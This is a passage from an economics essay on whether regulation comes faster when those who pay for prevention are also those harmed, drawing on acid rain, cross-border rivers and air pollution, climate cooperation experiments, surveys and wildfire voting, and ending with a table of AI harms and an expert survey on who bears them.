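Party politics may have mattered too. The Greens did not enter the West German federal parliament until March 1983, nine months after the Stockholm conference, but they had already won seats in several state parliaments and were taking votes from the governing parties. Their rise was partly a result of the alarm about forests, so it is hard to treat as a separate cause.

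### Midwestern power stations and north-eastern lakes

The United States had a similar mismatch inside its borders. Power stations in the Midwest burned high-sulphur coal, and the wind carried much of the smoke towards New York, New England and eastern Canada. Electricity customers in Ohio would pay for scrubbers, but many of the lakes that would recover were in the Adirondacks and Ontario.

According to Works in Progress, scientists attributed at least half of the acidification in Canada to American pollution. The Reagan administration replied that the damage was exaggerated and the remedy too expensive, and it stayed out of the 1985 Helsinki treaty. In 1988, Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney told Congress that acid rain had killed almost 15,000 lakes in Canada and damaged 150,000 more. He recalls that Reagan overruled his advisers in 1987 and told them they ought to "do something for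 Brian", but Reagan left office without limiting emissions.

Works in Progress argues that Canada persuaded the United States by stressing that acid rain was damaging lakes on both sides of the border and that Canada was already cutting emissions for America's benefit. A US federal research programme confirmed in 1990 that many American lakes were acidic, and Congress passed the acid rain law that year.

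Two changes of personnel in January 1989 offer another explanation. George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, succeeded Reagan. In the Senate, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a state that mined high-sulphur coal, stepped down as majority leader, a post with great influence over which bills come to a vote. His successor, George Mitchell, came from Maine, which lies downwind. The same people would have paid for the law and benefited from it in 1988 as in 1990, but by 1990 a senator from a downwind state controlled the agenda.

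Economists later found that most of the measured benefit of the 1990 law was to human health, and much less came from healthier lakes and forests. Sulphur dioxide turns into fine particles, which people breathe in Ohio and Pennsylvania as well as in Maine. The people who paid for the cuts and the people harmed by the pollution therefore overlapped more than either side had realised in the 1980s.

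Works in Progress gives these health effects as one reason why governments dealt with acid rain faster than climate change. This is doubtful for the United States, because some of the strongest evidence that fine particles shorten lives appeared after 1990, and the political argument before then was mostly about lakes, forests and miners' jobs. Few Midwestern voters knew about the danger, so most could not demand protection from it.

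### Did countries that polluted themselves more cut more?

Murdoch and Sandler collected data to compare many countries at once. The final version of the study (Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent 1997) covers 25 countries, one fewer than the working paper.

Their model, unlike the earlier formula, allows for neighbours' cuts. If a country cuts *q* tonnes and a share *a* of its sulphur lands at home, the reduction in its own fallout is

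*a*·*q* + *Q*,

where *Q* is the reduction it gets from its neighbours' cuts. A self-interested government should cut more when *a* is large and less when *Q* is large.

To test this, Murdoch and Sandler counted only the cuts that no treaty required, which were all cuts up to 1985 and, for 1990, those beyond the 30 percent in the Helsinki Protocol. They then estimated how these voluntary cuts varied with the domestic share, the neighbours' cuts, national income, political freedom, forest cover and, as a rough measure of cost, dependence on coal.

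In the preferred version of the model, a country whose domestic share was ten percentage points higher made voluntary cuts about 89,000 tonnes larger by 1990. That effect is large, since Denmark's total emissions in 1980 were only 226,000 tonnes, but it is uncertain. If the domestic share had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Other versions put the figure anywhere from 37,000 to 149,000 tonnes, and most of those estimates are no more certain.

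Measuring cuts in tonnes makes the result harder to trust. Because of their size, large countries have a larger share of their sulphur land within their own borders, and they also have more tonnes to cut. The model adjusts for national income and the size of each country's target, but with so few countries it may not remove the effect of size entirely.

The evidence of free-riding looks much stronger. For every tonne of sulphur that neighbours' voluntary cuts kept out of a country, its own voluntary cuts by 1990 were 3.9 tonnes smaller. About a quarter of a typical country's emissions land at home, so emitting four extra tonnes adds about one tonne there. The estimate therefore implies that governments cancelled out nearly all the benefit of their neighbours' cuts, which would require a remarkably exact response.

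Geography could produce much of this pattern without any free-riding. West Germany made the largest voluntary cut and bordered East Germany, which fell furthest short of the 30 percent target. In a sample of 26, a few such pairs can make it look as if countries cut more because their neighbours cut less.

West Germany's response to the damage in its forests does not seem to have been typical either. Forest cover did not predict how much a country cut its emissions, and when Murdoch and Sandler left out the Soviet Union and Turkey, countries with more damaged conifers had cut less. The damage may have been worse there because those countries had failed to clean up.

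### Sulphur and nitrogen oxides

Murdoch and Sandler repeated the analysis for nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain but travel further. Between 12 and 49 percent of a country's sulphur fell within its own borders, compared with at most 11 percent of its nitrogen oxides. The same governments treated the two pollutants very differently. Seven countries had already cut sulphur emissions by more than 30 percent by 1985, the year of the Helsinki treaty. Nitrogen oxide emissions did not generally decline in the 1980s, and the 1988 Sofia Protocol only required governments to return them to 1987 levels by the end of 1994.

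This is what the overlap claim predicts, and comparing two pollutants in the same countries removes many differences in wealth and politics. But the polluters also differed. In 1980 power stations and industry emitted about 85 percent of Europe's sulphur, and governments owned or closely controlled many of the power stations. More than half of the nitrogen oxides came from vehicles. It is easier for a minister to order a state electricity company to fit scrubbers than to persuade millions of drivers to pay for cleaner cars. Scientists were also less sure about the harm from nitrogen. In the nitrogen data, countries with a higher domestic share did not make reliably larger cuts.

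Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, found that pollution flows between countries did little to explain which European governments supported acid rain rules. The cost of regulation and access to clean technology mattered more. Sprinz also describes work by Sætevik on North Sea pollution, in which countries that received more pollution than they sent out favoured stricter rules than countries that sent out more. This pattern fits Norway and Britain well, but it concerns only what governments asked for, and countries that receive more pollution than they send out are mainly asking others to pay.

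### Rivers that cross borders

Comparisons between countries leave too many other possible causes, so several economists have instead studied places where pollution from one jurisdiction harms the next. Rivers suit this purpose because their direction of flow is known.

Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* uses United Nations monitoring data to compare rivers that cross borders with those that stay inside one country. The results suggest that free-riding may make international rivers substantially dirtier, but they change when Sigman allows for each country's general level of pollution. Some of the apparent border effect may therefore come from which countries share rivers. A companion paper, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002), found slightly cleaner water where the countries sharing a river traded more with each other, perhaps because they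 had more to bargain with.

*Biases in International Environmental Datasets* examines European river monitoring from 1965 to 2005. It finds more complete reporting where one country lies upstream of another, and less monitoring in river basins under heavier environmental pressure. Comparisons of international and domestic rivers may therefore partly reflect where governments chose to measure.

Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, avoid much of this by following the same monitoring stations while the borders around them moved. Brazil went from 3,991 counties in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 because districts kept breaking away to form new counties. When a border moves closer to a station, some of the people downstream can no longer vote in the upstream mayor's elections.

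Their data consist of 5,989 readings from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream stations. The readings measure biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that bacteria need to break down the waste in the water. This demand rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for every kilometre closer a station was to the point where the river left the county. At a constant rate, a station ten kilometres closer would have had 16 to 34 percent more pollution. Each additional border a river crossed between two stations added 3 percent.

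Satellite images of lights at night suggest that the extra pollution came from settlement near the river, which grew more in the downstream parts of counties. Counties in Brazil control zoning, and officials had apparently been more willing to allow housing without sewers where the waste would soon reach another county.

The main weakness is that districts do not break away at random. Residents of a growing district might want their own mayor and also produce more sewage. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compared counties that had all split but whose borders had moved by different distances, and checked that the pattern was absent in the years before the split. They also found smaller border effects where upstream and downstream counties could negotiate more easily. These checks make self-interest a much better explanation than local growth. The evidence that pollution growth slows just after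 the river enters the next county is weaker.

By their account, Sigman had already found something similar in the United States. When the federal government let a state run its own water pollution programme, water quality downstream of that state fell by 4 percent, a loss worth about $17 million a year. Authority had passed to officials who answered to fewer of the victims, the reverse of what happens under a treaty.

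*Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* tests the opposite change. It examines what happened after the central government made local leaders' promotion depend partly on water quality at provincial borders. The pollutants that counted towards promotion declined there, but heavy metals, which were excluded, did not. People downstream had no more votes than before, but the pollution that harmed them could now hurt upstream officials' chances of promotion.

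Governments can also harm countries downstream by building dams that reduce or disrupt the flow of water. In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) found that dams are more common in parts of river basins some distance upstream of a foreign country. Treaties on shared rivers and finance from international lenders may weaken this tendency.

### Polluters near downwind borders

Air pollution allows a similar test because wind carries it across borders, except that polluters can choose where to build. In 1907 Georgia persuaded the Supreme Court that fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee were damaging its forests and orchards.

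In *Gone with the Wind*, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017) asked whether such cases are typical. They mapped 16,211 major American air polluters and, for comparison, 20,536 sites that generate hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of site need roads, workers and water, but the wind carries only the air pollution into the next state.

Air polluters were more likely than waste generators to be near a downwind border. Monogan and colleagues explain in a summary of the study that the odds of a site being an air polluter rather than a waste generator fall by 22.4 percent between the downwind border and the point in the state furthest from it. They also report that the effect was stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes.

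The design doesn't show whether states steer polluters to the border or firms choose to go there. Firms have a reason to do so, because angry neighbours in another state cannot vote out the officials who issue their permits. Earlier research found little evidence that states inspect border plants less strictly, so the bias may arise when states or firms choose the site.

Power stations could also be near borders because they need cooling water, and rivers form many borders. Morehouse and Rubin (2021), in *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?*, report that 57 percent of American coal-fired generating units are within five kilometres of a county border and 25 percent are within five kilometres of a state border. To separate the influence of wind on siting from that of water, they compared how much of each plant's home county or state lay downwind of the plant with how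 much lay upwind. If builders had ignored the wind, the downwind area would have been smaller about half the time.

The final version of *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) finds that builders disproportionately placed coal plants where they exposed less of the home county or state to their pollution. Gas plants, which pollute much less, showed no such pattern, although many also need cooling water. Within six hours, half of the coal plants' emissions had left the state and 99 percent had left the county.

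Concern for local people is only one possible motive for building plants where the smoke will blow into another county. Federal law can impose expensive controls on a county whose monitors record dirty air, so a firm would gain from having its smoke recorded elsewhere even if it did not care about anyone's health. The Clean Air Act did little to change the pattern, though it seems to have encouraged firms to locate more coal plants in counties away from state borders.

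### Tall chimneys

A taller chimney can send an existing plant's pollution further away. The smoke then starts above the still air near the ground, so less of it reaches nearby streets. It also stays up longer, which gives sulphur dioxide more time to turn into acid before it lands.

Britain built tall chimneys for its new power stations after the deadly London smog of 1952. They helped clean the air in British towns but didn't remove any sulphur. In the United States, the Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on the concentration of pollutants near the ground, which a plant could often meet more cheaply with a tall chimney than with a scrubber. Congress restricted the practice in 1977, but Morehouse and Rubin count nearly 300 American chimneys of at least 500 feet, including 15 of at least 1,000 feet.

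Tall chimneys complicate the theory because they can change the share of a country's pollution damage that falls at home, which the theory treats as fixed by geography. In the earlier example, a country with half the damage at home makes 50 percent of the cut that would be best for the world. If taller chimneys lower its share of the damage to a fifth, it has reason to make only 20 percent of that cut. Harm close to home did prompt governments to act in these cases, but they acted partly by moving the harm elsewhere.

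### From places to dates

Nearly all the border studies compare places under the same national law. They show that officials and firms allow more pollution where outsiders will receive it, which is direct evidence that they behave differently when those who pay for regulation are also those harmed. They do not show that a parliament would have passed a law sooner if more of the victims had been its own voters. Pollution at a country's borders could be high or low regardless of when, or whether, it passed a law.

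American air pollution law offers some evidence on timing, because Congress and the EPA dealt with both local and cross-border harm from the same pollutants. The 1970 act set national standards that each state had to meet in its own air. Later amendments also required states to limit pollution that harmed their neighbours' air, but for decades the EPA did little to enforce this requirement on upwind states. Its Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which covers 27 states, came only in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2014. Delaware, New York and other downwind states were still suing over pollution from upwind at the end of the 2010s.

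The gap of about forty years overstates the difference. The acid rain law of 1990 had already cut sulphur from upwind power stations, so for that pollutant the delay was closer to twenty years. Regulators in 1970 also lacked the computer models needed to prove that smoke from one state causes illness in another, so some delay would have occurred even if every state had cared about its neighbours.

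In China's recent clean-up, those who paid and those harmed were largely the same people, because residents of its large cities breathe much of the pollution from their own power stations and factories. According to Works in Progress, public anger over smog peaked in 2013, after which the government declared a "war on pollution" and tightened its rules on industry. Sulphur dioxide emissions more than halved in six years. By 2013, scrubbers had been available for decades, and people in Chinese cities had been breathing the smoke for just as long. China had also become much richer over those decades and could better afford clean air.

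## Experiments, surveys and votes on distant harm

In the border studies, officials and firms let more pollution fall on outsiders, but the residents upstream seldom made that decision themselves. Experimenters can give ordinary people a similar choice. They set how much a sacrifice costs, who benefits and when, and they pay participants according to their choices, so participants earn more real money by choosing selfishly.

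### Paying now for a benefit later

In 1995 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people had little motive to pay for climate protection that later generations would enjoy. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes a game that tested this.

Six anonymous players each received €40. Over ten rounds, they chose how much to pay into a shared account and kept the rest. The researchers spent the money in the account on a climate advertising campaign. If the group paid in at least €120, half of its money, each player earned another €45. If it fell short, the players had a 90 percent chance of losing that €45.

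If all six players pay €20, each finishes with €65. If nobody pays, each keeps €40 and has a one in ten chance of the €45, for an average total of €44.50. Everyone gains when the group reaches the target, but each player would rather the others paid.

The researchers then varied what happened to the €45. Some groups would receive it the next day and others after seven weeks. For the rest, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which absorb carbon and provide timber for people decades from now. The Max Planck Society's release *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results:

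| What happened to the €45 | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in per group |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the players the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Paid to the players after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Spent on oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The payers receive the whole benefit in both of the first two versions, so these versions differ only in the delay. The effect of the seven-week delay is uncertain, because even if it made no difference, a gap as wide as seven groups against four would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

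With the oak trees, the benefit went to other people, came decades later and, as the Long Now Foundation notes in its account of the study, came as trees rather than cash. Someone who cared about future people but not much about oak trees might have kept the cash. The drop from €83 to €57 is in the direction the overlap claim predicts, but the experiment can't show how much of it occurred because the people paying were not the ones who would benefit.

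Players in the oak version still gave €9.50 each, nearly a quarter of their money, when a purely selfish player would have given nothing. Some of them may have valued the advertising, which the money bought whether or not the group reached its target. One group got as far as €116. Milinski, who led the team, called the overall result a disaster, but Jacquet was more hopeful because the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish each other. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, used a later version of the game and found that messages about leaving a good legacy made players more willing to pay for future people.

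### One group's restraint, the next group's resources

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which the people who pay are never the people harmed. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, it stays empty and every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow. A player who takes all 20 units earns a dollar. A player who takes 10, the fair share, gives up 50 cents of that, which later groups cannot repay.

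Even so, 68 percent of players took 10 units or fewer. But most pools collapsed at once. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only four still had a full pool, and no pool lasted until the fourth group. This is mostly because one person can exhaust the pool. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. When 68 percent of people take 10 units or fewer, only about 15 percent of random groups of five will have nobody who takes more.

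In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median (the middle proposal of the five). Three restrained players could now overrule two greedy ones, and all 20 pools survived until their games ended. With 68 percent of people willing to hold back, a random group would have had a restrained majority about 81 percent of the time. But the vote also changed people's choices. The share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88 percent, which raises the chance of a restrained majority to about 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues conclude that many people will make a sacrifice if they know that others can't cancel out its benefit.

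Unlike the rule on leaded petrol, this vote gave selfish people no reason to support restraint, because a selfish player in Hauser's game would vote to take all 20 units. The pools survived only because most players cared about the strangers who came after them. A majority can therefore accept a loss even when only other people benefit.

The sacrifice was small compared with what later groups stood to gain, though. Each player gave up 10 units, and later groups could expect about 200 units between them if they held back too. A player who gave those strangers' earnings a tenth of the weight of their own would have had enough reason to hold back. When the researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take from 50 units to 40, and then to 30, the chance of a pool surviving fell by about 15 percentage points each time. When they lowered the chance of another group from 80 percent to 70,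 and then to 60, it fell by only about 5 points each time. Players responded more to how much they had to give up than to the possibility that nobody would benefit.

Voting also failed to sustain most pools unless it bound everyone. In one version, three of the five players voted and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 percent of those pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions in only some countries.

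Nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide is too much. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some players only that the pool would collapse somewhere between 30 and 50 units. Binding votes still protected it far better than individual choices did. They also cite experiments in which democracy made matters worse, including one where players elected representatives to decide for them. Parliaments pass most environmental laws, so five people voting directly on a single number gives too favorable a picture of how such laws are made.

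### Fifty cents is not a fuel bill

Hauser and colleagues paid American online workers 50 cents to take part, plus a bonus of up to a dollar, and excluded the nearly half who failed a test on the rules. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) ran four standard games with 756 online players, some of whom could earn up to a dollar while others played for no money. The results were comparable to those from laboratories. This makes it less likely that online workers are unusually generous, but laboratory stakes are small too. Jacquet's players had €40 each, and no experimenter can ask a household for several hundred euros a year.

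The economist Louis Putterman, in a commentary on the experiment for Evonomics, thought real politics might do worse. People may care less about the future when protecting it would noticeably lower their standard of living, he argued, and wealth gives some people more influence than a single vote. Hauser's game has no player comparable to a firm that stands to lose $50 million.

Climate games often rely on students, who rarely have children to worry about or a coal mining job to protect. It's hard to know which way this biases the results. Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable, since the same kind of people played each one. They provide fairly good evidence that people give less when somebody else gets the benefit, and that a binding rule makes them more willing to give.

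### Losses that keep coming back

If people act because harm is near, those who suffer repeated damage should pay more to stop it. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate*, tested this with 540 students in groups of six. Under rules similar to those of the 2013 game, each student had £40 and each group had ten rounds to reach a target of £120. A group that missed the target had a 90 percent chance of losing all its remaining money.

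Two-thirds of the groups also faced smaller disasters. In rounds two, four, six and eight, each player lost money if their group had fallen behind on the payments needed to reach the final target. The loss was always £1 in one version, and rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16 in the other. A group that kept up with those payments avoided all of these losses at no extra cost.

Contributions rose as a disaster approached and fell afterwards. Only 9 of the 30 groups facing constant losses and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses avoided them all. The groups that faced disasters reached the final target about as often as those that faced none.

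Whether a group succeeded depended mostly on who was in it. Of the 540 students, 190 paid in less than the fair share of £20, and the others usually covered the gap until there were too many free-riders. Milinski and Innocenti call the 190 extortioners. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes them as a fixed type of person that is very likely about as common in real life. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the label applies to anyone who paid less than £20, including a student who paid £18, whether out of calculation, caution or confusion.

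The harm in this game was near, and it fell on the same six people who could have prevented it. But no player could bind the others, so each was like a motorist deciding whether to buy clean petrol alone. The result is good evidence that a group won't voluntarily restrain itself enough just because those who pay are also those harmed. The game didn't test whether the same students would have voted for a compulsory payment of £2 a round, but Hauser's results suggest that many would have.

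### Does climate change feel remote?

Psychological distance is how far away something feels. EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists, quotes a definition of it as a mental separation between oneself and other people, events or times. It differs from proximity of harm because a nearby flood can feel distant, or a faraway one close.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea, often assumed by campaigners and researchers, that people do little about climate change because they picture it happening far away or in the future. In opinion polls, most people describe climate change as happening now and close by. Those who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer don't reliably lead people to do more.

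This is a serious problem for the idea that voters put up with slow climate policy because they think the damage is far away, but less of a problem for the overlap claim. A farmer in Kansas may feel that drought is already ruining the farm and also correctly believe that a tax on American petrol would hardly change the rainfall there. Even if the drought were made more vivid, the farmer would still pay the tax while most of the benefit went to people in other countries and later decades.

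### One percent of income

People nevertheless tell interviewers that they are willing to pay. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more.

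If these answers are sincere, low overlap between those who pay and those harmed can't be stopping climate policy by making voters indifferent, because most of the benefit of that 1 percent would go to foreigners and people not yet born. Andre and colleagues found some evidence that the answers are sincere. In an American sample of 2,000 people, those who said they would give 1 percent also donated more real money to a climate charity. But people choose whether to give to charity and how much.

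People in countries more vulnerable to climate change were more willing to contribute one percent of their income, as we would expect if people pay more readily to prevent harm to themselves. But many of those countries are also poor, so one percent of income is less money, and people there may expect richer countries to pay most of the cost. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from these factors and how much from fear of the damage.

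The amount also matters. For an American family with an income of $50,000, 1 percent is $500 a year. That is several times Kyoto's cost to the average family in an early Clinton administration study, but less than a fifth of the industry-funded estimate. Such a family could sincerely answer yes to the survey and still oppose the treaty if it had heard the higher estimate.

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, asked 40,000 people in 20 countries about particular policies. Three beliefs shaped their support: whether the policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect poor households and how it would affect their own. Self-interest, effectiveness and fairness therefore all matter, but none is enough on its own to explain who supports a policy. Surveys can't easily show whether the belief or the support comes first, since someone who dislikes a fuel tax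 for other reasons may then decide that it wouldn't work.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues ran a better test by showing some respondents short videos. Watching an explanation of how climate policies work made people more supportive of them, but watching only a description of the damage from climate change did not. This agrees with van Valkengoed's review and suggests that many people who already accept that climate change is harmful doubt the policies meant to address it.

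### Fires and the ballot box

A vote measures willingness better than a survey answer does, because it can lead to a law that the voter must live with. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, studied four ballot measures on climate and energy in three Californian elections. They used the timing of wildfires to estimate how a recent fire nearby changed the vote.

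Among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points. Beyond 15 kilometres the effect was close to zero. In a 2019 draft, the increase was 4 to 6 points for everyone within 15 kilometres and declined slowly beyond that, so the distances depend on how the data are analysed. In both versions the effect came mainly from areas that vote Democratic and was nearly zero in Republican areas.

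One of the measures was Proposition 87 of 2006, which, according to Hazlett and Mildenberger's appendix, would have taxed Californian oil producers at 1.5 to 6 percent and spent $4 billion on clean energy. The fires made the harm feel nearer without changing who would pay for the measure or who would benefit. A resident of a burned valley who voted for the oil tax would have done almost nothing to prevent the next fire there. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that proximity to harm can change votes.

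A shift in votes near fires may have little effect on a statewide result. If one voter in twenty lived within 5 kilometres of a fire, a 6-point increase in support among them would have moved the statewide result by 0.3 points. Proposition 87 lost by about 9 points. Oil companies spent more than $90 million opposing it and told drivers that they would end up paying the tax at the pump.

The 2035 Initiative's *Wildfires make Democrats but not Republicans more likely to vote for climate policy* attributes the party difference to belief in climate science, since a voter who sees no connection between oil and fires has no new reason to tax oil after a fire. This is plausible, but Hazlett and Mildenberger observed how areas voted, not what individuals believed, and Democratic and Republican areas differ in many other ways.

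Experiencing wildfire may make Republicans more likely to support a remedy when it is local. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Baptism by Wildfire*, asked individuals about policies for adapting to fires and compared their answers with their exposure to flames and smoke. According to Stanford News, which describes a survey of 1,042 people, experience of wildfires may narrow the gap between the parties. The two studies need not conflict, because adaptation protects the people who pay for it, at least when their own county funds it, whereas cutting emissions mostly protects others. If the difference holds up, it supports the overlap claim better than the ballot measures do, but one survey of this size is thin evidence.

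### Floods and heat

The evidence on other disasters is mixed. Milinski and Innocenti cite two studies (Lohmann and Kontoleon; Rüttenauer) that surveyed the same British people before and after floods and heatwaves. Those who had lived through a flood or heatwave believed more strongly in climate change but didn't change their behaviour. Following the same people over time is better than comparing flooded and dry towns once, because people who choose to live beside a river may differ from those who don't.

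In *Climate Change Experiences Raise Environmental Concerns and Promote Green Voting* (2022), Hoffmann, Muttarak and colleagues found that more people worried about the environment, and more voted for Green parties, in European regions that had gone through unusual heat or dry spells. The effect was weaker in poorer regions and around the Mediterranean, where the heat is more dangerous. If fear of harm were the main cause, the hottest places would probably react most.

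*Extreme Weather Event Attribution Predicts Climate Policy Support across the World* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering about 72,000 people in 68 countries. It found that exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies. Support was higher among people who blamed extreme weather on climate change, regardless of their own exposure. Some of them probably supported climate policy first and interpreted the weather accordingly.

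Voters may also want help after a disaster more than they want prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money but not for money spent on preparing for disasters, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. The harm was domestic, and the voters who would suffer it also paid the taxes, yet presidents had little electoral reason to prevent it. This is some evidence against the claim that overlap speeds regulation, because pollution rules are also a form of prevention.

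### Why a willing majority may not get a law

Although 69 percent of people would give up 1 percent of their income, few countries charge them close to that much. One reason is that those who would pay expect to be in a minority. Our World in Data reports that people in the survey by Andre and colleagues guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would pay. People in every country guessed too low. Someone who will pay only if others do may then refuse, and a politician with the same mistaken belief will not propose the law. Hauser's vote removed this worry by binding everyone to the result, which a survey can't do.

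A second reason is that a survey doesn't specify how people would pay. People asked to give "one percent of income" aren't asked to accept a higher diesel price or the closure of a mine. A bill has to name the tax, so people can work out what they would lose.

Swiss citizens vote directly on many laws. In June 2021 they narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised the cost of motor fuel and air tickets. Two years later, 59 percent approved a law that committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050 and paid for new heating systems with subsidies instead of new taxes. In both years, the Alpine glaciers were melting and Switzerland bore only a tiny share of the damage from its own emissions. The most obvious difference between the two votes is the visible cost to households, but the war in Ukraine had also made imported gas look risky, so the design of the law may not explain the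 whole change.

Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, with 59 and 57 percent voting against. The state legislature capped emissions anyway in 2021, with permits that companies had to buy. Opponents who blamed the law for higher petrol prices forced a vote on repeal in 2024, and 62 percent voted to keep it. By then, revenue from the permits was funding buses and other local projects, and this time the law's defenders had more money than its opponents.

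## Who would be harmed by AI and who would pay for restraint

Artificial intelligence (AI) could harm different people in different ways. A phone scam using a cloned voice may cost one pensioner her savings, while a virus engineered with AI's help could kill people in every country. The overlap between those who pay for prevention and those who would suffer without it therefore depends on the kind of harm.

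### Four harms and their payers

The cost of restraint is whatever people give up when companies slow AI down, limit it or make it safer, including delayed benefits.

| Harm | Who suffers | When | In which country | Who pays for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or misuse that kills very many people | Nearly everyone, developers included | Perhaps within years, more likely within decades if at all | Every country | Developers and investors, who lose revenue; users, who get weaker services; patients awaiting treatments; states that fear rivals |
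| Job loss | Workers whose tasks AI can do, perhaps beginners first | Now and over the coming years | Wherever employers adopt AI | Employers, customers and investors, who forgo savings; workers whom AI would make more productive |
| Fraud and abuse | People whom criminals deceive, blackmail or depict in fake images | Now | Often not the criminal's own country | Developers, who build safeguards; honest users, who face checks and refusals |
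| Local effects of data centres | Neighbours and local electricity customers | From construction onwards | The country and district of the site | Developers and investors, who pay for cleaner sites; users, through prices; local workers who lose building jobs |

Who ultimately pays depends partly on how many companies a rule binds. If every developer has to run the same safety tests, they can all raise their prices, and users pay much of the cost, as drivers did for unleaded petrol. If only one developer runs the tests, its customers can leave for a rival when it raises prices, so its investors pay.

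Data centres resemble the power stations near downwind borders. Neighbours live with the noise, the generator exhaust and the demand for water and electricity, while the users may live on another continent. But the neighbours can vote in the district whose officials issue the permit, which people downwind of a power station usually could not do.

Fraud is closer to leaded petrol, because the honest users who have to prove their identity, or whose harmless requests a chatbot refuses, are also the people whom fraudsters target. Each is slightly inconvenienced and gets some protection. A criminal working from abroad weakens this overlap less than a foreign power station would, because developers can add safeguards wherever the criminal lives.

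### Vulnerable users, responsible developers

The broadest survey of expert opinion on who is at risk from AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The experts scored each group from 1 to 5 on its vulnerability to each risk and its responsibility for dealing with it.

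Users and the wider public got median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers got 3 or 4, mostly because they might face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply chips, data centres and data got 2 for most risks. The order was almost reversed for responsibility, where developers of general-purpose AI and governments got 4 or 5 and the affected public got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the most responsible groups have poor incentives because they are not the most vulnerable.

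This looks like low overlap between those who pay and those harmed, but the company responsible can pass the cost on to others. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap exists in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Governments regulate all three strictly, and airline passengers pay for much of their own safety through fares.

The experts also scored people by role. A developer's chief engineer counts as a developer, although she could also be defrauded or infected by a virus. This distinction makes sense for fraud or job loss, but for a catastrophe that kills people everywhere, it hides much of the overlap between those who would be harmed and those who would pay for restraint.

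The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 12 percent if they take practical precautions. Financial losses above $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, so these are not estimates of mass death. Even with precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm at 12 percent, and from inequality and unemployment at 11 percent.

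### Young workers

Some young people may already be losing jobs to AI, though economists disagree about how many. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, with less exposed ones. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed ones. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had mostly kept their jobs, and overall employment was still growing.

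Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records. They found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The data cover only about the first two years of widespread chatbot use.

Both findings could be right, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting the pay or hours of its current workers. The American gap may also have other causes, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed some of this doubt by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, but this adjustment can't rule out that firms chose to train fewer beginners for reasons unrelated to AI.

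If the American figures do reflect AI, there is little overlap between those harmed and those who would pay for restraint. A graduate who can't find a first job would gain from slower adoption, but employers and their customers would pay for it.

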